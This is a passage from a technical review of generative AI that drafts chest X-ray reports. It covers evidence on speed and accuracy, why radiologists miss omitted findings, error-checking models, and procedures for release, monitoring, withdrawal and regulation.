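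The wider literature is weak. The systematic review covers 101 studies of generated medical reports, 36 of them on chest X-rays. It rated none at low risk of bias, 15 at moderate risk and the other 86 at high or serious risk. Only five were prospective or took place in real clinical work. The review excluded preprints, so its findings may not apply to the newest models, but its rating of the safety evidence as "very low" certainty seems fair.

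### Writing from a draft in routine care

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published test of AI drafts in daily use. The study followed radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area, from November 2023 to April 2024. A small model built at the hospital drafted a report within seconds of each X-ray, and radiologists who had access could load the draft into their reporting software and edit it.

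The team compared 11,980 reports written from drafts, 82% of them on chest X-rays, with an equal number that the same radiologists wrote just before they started using the model. Average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. The 95% confidence interval for the 29-second reduction is wide, from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists without access to the drafts showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation.

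For chest X-rays, the median number of words the radiologists changed, added or removed was equal to 31% of the draft's length. Some of these edits were presumably stylistic.

Other radiologists graded 800 of the final reports without knowing which had started from a draft. Clinical accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, and neither did omissions when the team analyzed each type of error separately. Corrections issued after signing were similarly rare, with 16 before the model was introduced and 17 with it. Corrections are a weak measure, though, because they include only the errors that someone noticed.

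This is reassuring about large effects, but the review could have missed small ones. It included 200 chest X-ray reports written from drafts and 200 without. If 10% of the reports written without drafts had an omission, the comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 20%. Dangerous omissions are much rarer, and detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 reports in each group. Radiologists also chose when to use a draft, and they may have avoided drafts for difficult cases.

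The same study separately tested pneumothorax alerts that clinicians never saw. Among 97,651 X-rays, 33 showed an unexpected pneumothorax that had led a radiologist to contact the treating team. The system, which relied on the text of the drafts, flagged 24 of the 33 (73%). Radiologists had described eight of the other nine as small, suspected or uncertain but still contacted the treating team, while the drafts stated that there was no significant pneumothorax.

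The 33 cases include only those that a radiologist caught. If a radiologist had accepted a draft that wrongly reported no pneumothorax, the final report would have repeated the error, and the case would have counted as a correct negative. Few radiologists were using the drafts at the time, so this probably had little effect on the 73%. The effect would be much larger in a hospital where every radiologist works from drafts, so such a hospital can't measure missed findings by comparing drafts with its own final reports.

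A smaller experiment also found time savings. In a second *Radiology* study led by Hong, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with drafts from AIRead. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that average reading time fell by 14 seconds per image and that sensitivity rose for certain findings. An accompanying editorial cautioned that the model doesn't use earlier films or the clinical context. But drafts don't always save time. In a study of drafted impressions described in the systematic review, radiologists took longer to edit the model's text (18.3 seconds) than the comparison version (12.2 seconds).

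### The First Read results

On November 30, 2026, the company Aidoc announced more favorable results for its own product, First Read, which drafts reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. The study covered more than 20,000 cases, and independent subspecialist radiologists graded the reports without knowing which ones had involved First Read, according to *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that radiologists who drafted reports with the system made significantly fewer major diagnostic errors. The system is still investigational, although *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that it has a breakthrough designation from the US regulator.

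Blinded outside graders and a large number of cases are strengths, and the result is plausible because a draft that reports an effusion the radiologist would have overlooked can prevent an error. Before relying on the finding, however, a hospital needs to know the starting error rate, the result for chest X-rays separately from CT, and who decided which cases got a draft. Cutting major errors by a third would spare 10 patients in every 1,000 if the rate started at 3%, but only one if it started at 0.3%. If radiologists chose the cases, they may have used First Read on easier films, which could explain the lower error rate.

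A reduction in total errors can also hide an increase in one kind, such as omissions.

### Why an omission can be harder to catch

A radiologist can check a false statement with one glance at the place it names, but to catch an omission they have to search the whole film as if there were no draft. When the drafts are usually right, most of these searches find nothing missing, and they use up the time the draft was supposed to save.

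Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion instead of checking it. Huang, Zhu and Ni note that the risk is greatest when checking is complex, as it is when a radiologist looks for findings the report left out.

Let m be the share of findings that the draft omits, d the share of those omitted findings that the radiologist catches, and c the share of correctly drafted findings that the radiologist wrongly deletes. Then

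final miss rate = m × (1 − d) + (1 − m) × c

Suppose that a radiologist working alone misses 20% of findings, that the draft omits 30%, and that the radiologist wrongly deletes 2% of the correct ones:

| Omitted findings that the radiologist catches | Final miss rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 25.4% |

In the middle row, the draft reduces overall misses from 20% to 16.4%. But if the radiologist would have caught 65% of the omitted findings without a draft, misses among those findings rise from 35% to 50%. The overall rate doesn't show that patients whose disease the generator omits are worse off. If those patients mostly have disease behind the heart, or a rare disease, the same groups of patients are harmed every time.

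### Whether experiments bear this out

The randomized study that Chapagai and colleagues cite provides experimental evidence that a systematically biased model can mislead clinicians. The study did not involve report drafts, but it is a reason not to assume that an expert will correct all of a model's errors.

Another warning comes from a study by Hong and colleagues in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*, in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays using drafts from KARA-CXR. Reading time fell by about a quarter, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). As the study went on, the radiologists accepted a growing share of drafts unchanged. The researchers saw this as a sign of growing confidence and called for research into how it affects diagnosis, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see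 significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. If the drafts did not improve during the study, the radiologists must have changed, perhaps because they got used to the model's style or were checking less.

Neither study compares how often radiologists catch omissions and false statements, and the other assisted-reading studies described here don't show which are harder to catch. At Northwestern, drafts made no detectable difference to omissions or extraneous statements in the final reports, but calculating how often radiologists caught each kind of error would also require knowing how many of each the drafts contained. The Mayo Clinic reviewers were deliberately looking for errors, with the film in front of them, and still mostly flagged different ones. However, the published agreement figures combine omissions with faulty sentences. The claim that omissions are harder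 to catch therefore rests mainly on how people search images. That argument is strong, and a hospital should plan as if the claim were true, but these studies don't measure how much harder omissions are to catch.

A hospital can measure it by planting errors in drafts for old films, where no patient is at risk. Each film should have one finding that a panel saw without CT. Staff prepare the film in five conditions: no draft, a correct draft, a draft that doesn't mention the finding, a draft that denies it, and a draft that reports it but adds a false one. Each radiologist reads each film once, in one condition, and the conditions rotate between radiologists. The useful comparisons are:

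| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Finding unmentioned in the draft, against no draft | How much an omission lowers detection |
| Finding denied, against unmentioned | Whether a denial misleads more than silence |
| False finding added, against no draft | How often a false statement gets into the final report |

A test needs about 135 readings in each condition to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% without a draft to 65% with a draft that omits the finding, and more if several radiologists read the same films. Most of the drafts should be correct, as in practice, because radiologists who find an error in every other draft will soon stop trusting them. The pace should also match a normal shift, because a radiologist with unlimited time can search every film from scratch, and the test would then show only that careful readers catch omissions.

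## Checking individual reports and deciding on release

Tests before release estimate how often a generator omits findings, but they can't identify which reports will have omissions. Software that checks each report as it is generated can flag some of those reports. These checks can't compensate for a generator that fails its tests, so a hospital also needs a procedure for deciding whether to use the generator.

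### A second model that reads the film

A checker that reads only the report text can't find most omissions, because a finding that is missing from the whole report leaves no mismatch to detect. *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) describes a text-only checker that flagged 90 of 638 CT reports (14.1%), 80 of them for mismatches between or within sections.

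The alternative is to have a second model read the X-ray independently and flag any finding that the report doesn't affirm. RAD-LINTER, which Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, presented in November 2026, works this way. An existing image classifier gives each film a score from 0 to 1 for nine findings: atelectasis, consolidation, pneumothorax, edema, effusion, pneumonia, enlarged heart, nodule and mass. A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters then compares the nine scores with the report. It never receives the film itself. Its training teaches it these rules:

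| What the report does with the finding | Score of 0.6 or more | Score of 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms it | No flag | Flag: contradiction |
| Mentions it with uncertain wording | Flag: hedging | No flag |
| Denies it | Flag: omission | No flag |
| Doesn't mention it | Flag: omission | No flag |

Scores between 0.2 and 0.6 never trigger a flag. A faint line of atelectasis could easily score in that range, so a report that omits it would pass. The scores also don't indicate which side a finding is on, so a report that puts a left-sided collapse on the right passes too.

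Cheng and colleagues first tested checkers on reports with inserted errors, but a model that saw only the report reached an F1 of 0.905 without any image evidence. They replaced that test with groups of four pairs. Each group combines two unedited reports with two sets of scores from other patients:

| | High atelectasis score | Low atelectasis score |
|---|---|---|
| Report A: "no atelectasis" | Should flag | Consistent |
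| Report B: "atelectasis is present" | Consistent | Should flag |

The other eight findings agree in all four pairs. A checker that ignores the scores must give the same answer to both pairs with report A, so it gets one right and one wrong. A checker that ignores the report fails in the same way, so both have 50% accuracy.

The baseline was a set of keyword rules that match the name of a finding and words such as "no" or "possible" within 50 characters of it. The main test had 131 groups, or 524 pairs. Another test had 181 groups and included reports on which two automatic labelers disagreed.

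| Result | RAD-LINTER | Keyword rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged correctly | 98.5% | 80.5% |
| Groups with all four pairs correct | 94.4% | 56.5% |
| Omissions flagged | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Hedged findings flagged | 98.0% | 64.7% |
| Contradictions flagged | 98.0% | 77.1% |
| Consistent pairs wrongly flagged | 0.6% | 24.4% |
| Pairs judged correctly, test with disputed reports | 93.4% | 75.3% |

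The rules detected omissions as well as the language model did, presumably because it is easy to check whether the word "effusion" is missing or follows "no". The language model was better at detecting hedged findings and contradictions, and it raised far fewer false flags. When a report affirmed a finding and the score was high, the rules still raised a flag about 30% of the time. The language model needed its training. Without it, the same model flagged 224 of the 262 inconsistent pairs but also 210 of the 262 consistent ones.

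The 98.5% measures agreement with the classifier's scores, not their accuracy. If the classifier gives a high effusion score to a film without an effusion, flagging a correct report of no effusion counts as a correct answer. Software also labelled which findings each report affirmed, and no clinician checked those labels. The tests never paired a film with its own report. Of the 131 groups, 99 concerned atelectasis or an enlarged heart, and none concerned pneumothorax. The researchers also revised the training after an early version did poorly on the same tests. The study is decent evidence that a small model can read reports reliably, but it doesn't show how many real omissions the whole system would catch.

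Agreement with radiologists is harder to achieve. *RadRef* (2026) presents a score for rating a report without a reference report. Two radiologists counted errors in 100 generated reports and in the original reports for the same studies. The score's ranking of the two reports matched the radiologists' in 63.0% of studies, or 68.5% in another configuration, while guessing would give about 50%. This task differs from RAD-LINTER's and is much closer to what a hospital needs to know.

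### Omissions caught and false flags per 1,000 reports

As an example with invented rates, suppose a generator writes 1,000 reports, and 100 of them each omit one of the nine findings. The classifier gives a high score to 70% of the omitted findings, and the language model reads 97% of the reports correctly. The checker then catches 100 × 0.70 × 0.97, or about 68 omissions.

False flags come mainly from the other 900 reports. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives a high score to 3% of absent findings. Treating all nine findings as absent and the errors as independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

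1 − 0.97⁹ = 24%

That makes 216 reports with a false flag, so about three in four flagged reports would have nothing missing. A stricter threshold reduces the false flags but also catches fewer omissions:

| Checker | Omissions caught | Omissions left | Reports with a false flag | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 70% of omitted findings, 3% false | 68 | 32 | 216 | 24% |
| Finds 55%, 1% false | 53 | 47 | 78 | 40% |
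| Finds 30%, 3% false | 29 | 71 | 216 | 12% |

The last row shows a checker that tends to miss the same findings as the generator. It could have the same overall sensitivity as the checker in the first row. Suppose the 1,000 films show 500 findings, of which the generator reported 400 and omitted 100. A classifier that detects 320 of the reported findings and 30 of the omitted ones has a sensitivity of 350/500, or 70%, but 320 of those 350 findings were already in the reports.

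The useful measure of a checker is therefore its sensitivity on films where this generator omitted a finding that the panel saw without CT. A vendor's overall sensitivity figure isn't enough to decide whether the checker is worth having. The checker and the generator are more likely to miss the same findings if they share an image encoder or learned from the same reports. A classifier trained on radiologists' labels of the images, or on labels from CT, has a better chance of catching what the generator missed.

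A flag, like a conformal guarantee, is only as reliable as the score it is based on. Radiologists should read the film before they see any flags, and they should not assume that an unflagged report is complete. In the first row of the table, 32 reports with omissions are not flagged.

### A release procedure

The order below puts the cheap tests first, so that a poor generator fails before it takes up much of the radiologists' time.

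| Step | Failure it catches | Failure it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensitivity floors | Frequent omissions of a listed finding | Findings not on the list, or too rare to test |
| 2. Image-dependence test | Reports written from text or habit | Honest misreading of the film |
| 3. Radiologist review | Misleading wording; omissions that readers don't correct | Findings that every reader overlooks |
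| 4. Silent trial | Problems with local scanners, patients and data links | Changes in how radiologists read once they have drafts |
| 5. Monitoring | Decline after release; reader complacency | Omissions in patients whom nobody examines again |
| 6. Withdrawal | Continued use after a known failure | Harm done before the limit is reached |

The hospital sets a minimum sensitivity for each finding, side and zone before it sees any generated reports. It also needs a limit on false alarms, because a generator that reports every finding on every film would meet any minimum sensitivity. The more harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, the higher the minimum should be.

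Requiring a generator to pass too many floors will rule out almost every generator, including good ones. If a good generator has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent floors, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all (0.8²⁰). It is more practical to make the floors binding for about five dangerous combinations, such as pneumothorax on bedside films, and to collect enough cases for a good generator to have a 95% chance of passing each one. It then has a 77% chance of passing all five. A poor result on any of the other 15 can prompt a closer review.

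A generator that fails only on bedside films could still be useful for outpatients. The software should then block drafts for bedside films, since staff on a night shift can easily forget a written instruction not to use them.

The swap and occlusion tests of image dependence need a pass mark for each binding finding, because a good pooled result can hide a finding that the generator reports without relying on the image. A swap premium just above zero shows only that the film has some influence on the report, so the hospital should set the pass mark higher and require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed it.

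The radiologist review combines a blinded review of drafts with a reading test in which some drafts contain planted omissions. The reading test matters more for safety because the signed report is what reaches the patient. The radiologist and the generator will both miss some of the same findings. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) cites an internal validation in which the company's drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That is a real benefit if it holds up elsewhere, but the drafts also missed the other 37%.

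In a silent trial, the generator drafts a report for every eligible new film, but nobody treating the patient sees the drafts. This exposes faults that a prepared test set can't show, such as a scanner that sends images in an unexpected format or a data link that drops the lateral view. It is also the last chance to compare drafts with reports by radiologists who haven't seen them. One radiologist should review disagreements between the drafts and the signed reports every day, because a draft may mention a dangerous finding that the signed report left out.

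The trial should last until it has collected enough cases, which can be impractical for rare findings. At Northwestern, only about one film in 3,000 showed an unexpected pneumothorax that led a radiologist to call the treating team. At that rate, a hospital that takes 200 films a day would see one every 15 days and need about 15 months to collect 30. The enriched test set is better for such findings, and the silent trial is better for common ones.

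### Monitoring after release

The basic tool is an audit of randomly chosen films, in which a second radiologist reads each film without seeing the draft or the signed report. The hospital then compares that reading with both. It looks at omissions in the drafts to see whether the generator has changed, and at how many remain in the signed reports to see whether radiologists are still catching them.

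Auditing more films each week reveals a problem sooner. Suppose drafts normally omit an important finding on 5% of films and the rate doubles to 10%. An audit needs about 180 films for an 80% chance of detecting the change, which takes 12 weeks at 15 films a week. In that time, a hospital producing 200 drafts a day would produce about 840 more drafts with omissions than it would at the normal rate. At 60 films a week, the audit would take three weeks and the excess would be about 210. It makes sense to audit more films in the first months and again after any change to the model or the scanners.

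Later CT scans can reveal findings that the generator, the signing radiologist and perhaps the auditor all missed. Software can list patients who had a CT within two days of the X-ray and pick out findings that appear only in the CT report. A radiologist then checks whether each was visible on the X-ray. But the omission itself can prevent the CT. If doctors order a CT for 30% of patients with a reported opacity but only 10% of those whose lungs are reported as clear, nine in ten of the false "clear" reports never enter the comparison. CT follow-up is useful for finding individual misses and tracking trends, but it can't give the true omission rate.

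Two easier checks are also worth running. A weekly count of how often drafts mention each finding can reveal a sudden change, such as a drop in mentions of effusions from 50 to 25 per 1,000 drafts after a software update. Rerunning the original test set shows whether the model itself has changed, but it can't detect a change in patients or equipment because the test films stay the same.

### When to withdraw the generator

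A rule that any missed pneumothorax means withdrawal would shut down every generator. If a hospital sees 30 pneumothoraces a month, a generator with a sensitivity of 90% will omit about three of them from its drafts. Reasonable conditions for suspending drafts would be:

- The vendor changes the model without telling the hospital.
- The omission rate in the audit exceeds the limit set before release.
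- Two omissions of the same critical finding reach signed reports within a month.
- The weekly count for a finding halves and nobody can explain why.

The hospital should name a person who can switch off the drafts without asking the vendor, and it needs enough radiologists to keep reporting without drafts. If cases of one kind cause the problem, suspending drafts for those cases may be enough. Switching off the generator doesn't correct reports that radiologists have already signed, so someone has to decide which films to read again. The most urgent are films taken since the last satisfactory audit whose drafts described the finding in question as absent.

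### What regulators and professional bodies require

Regulators must approve such software before it can be sold for clinical use, but their approval doesn't replace any of these steps. As of late 2026, the rules were most developed in South Korea and least settled in the United States.

**United States.** Software that analyzes medical images is a medical device under US law, so a company needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market it. As of September 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. That same month, however, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported clearance for detection software built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model. The software marks suspected abnormalities on the film.

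First Read, the Aidoc product with favorable early reader results, has a Breakthrough Device Designation for drafting chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (June 2026). The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA during development and priority when it applies. The FDA grants it before deciding whether a device is safe and effective, so it is not clearance. A subsidiary of Radiology Partners has the same designation for a similar product, and Harrison.ai announced one in November for software that it describes as investigational. According to Harrison.ai's announcement, only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorization. That figure probably understates how many will eventually succeed, since some are still in development, but a buyer shouldn't treat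 the designation as a sign that approval is close.

The FDA has not said what evidence it will require for report generators. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out expectations for evidence. The comment period ended on October 19. The paper's ideas resemble how hospitals assess doctors, with benchmark tests in place of exams. Real-world testing would follow. According to DHInsights, this could range from a limited analysis of past cases to a full "shadow deployment", or silent trial.

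The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in return for more monitoring afterward. This would be risky for omissions unless audits were mandatory, because an omission may never lead to a complaint.

In testimony to an FDA advisory committee, the American College of Radiology (ACR) called for comparisons with expert-validated reference standards, hallucination rates from real clinical use, and tests of whether a model gives consistent results on similar cases. It also wants safeguards to depend on who uses the software and whether that person can catch an error before it affects care.

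Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed tension pneumothorax can kill, so there is a strong case for class IIb or III. In all three classes, an independent organization called a notified body must assess the product before the company can apply the CE mark and sell it. The company must also provide a clinical evaluation, monitor the product after release and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, but they don't yet apply to these devices.

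**South Korea.** A separate law for digital medical products took effect on January 24, 2025, according to slides from the safety ministry (Kwon, 2025). The ministry has since approved at least two report generators in class III, the second-highest of its four risk classes. The first was Soombit.ai's AIRead, approved by April 2026 (Biotech Review, *Beyond the Headline*). Deepnoid's M4CXR, which drafts text on 41 types of finding, followed in June (Kim, 2026). The ministry had approved M4CXR's clinical trial plan in August 2025 (Asia Business Daily, *Deepnoid Receives MFDS Approval for Clinical Trial Plan of Generative AI 'M4CXR'*).

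Korean specialists have been more cautious than their regulator. For a 2025 position statement of the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology, 20 thoracic radiologists tried AIRead and the related KARA-CXR on 60 films from their own hospitals, covering six clinical settings. According to a summary by jryoungw, in *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, the radiologists reached a positive consensus only for health screening, not for emergency departments or intensive care. For screening, they considered the drafts reliable and their use appropriate in hospitals with radiologists, as long as a radiologist validates every report.
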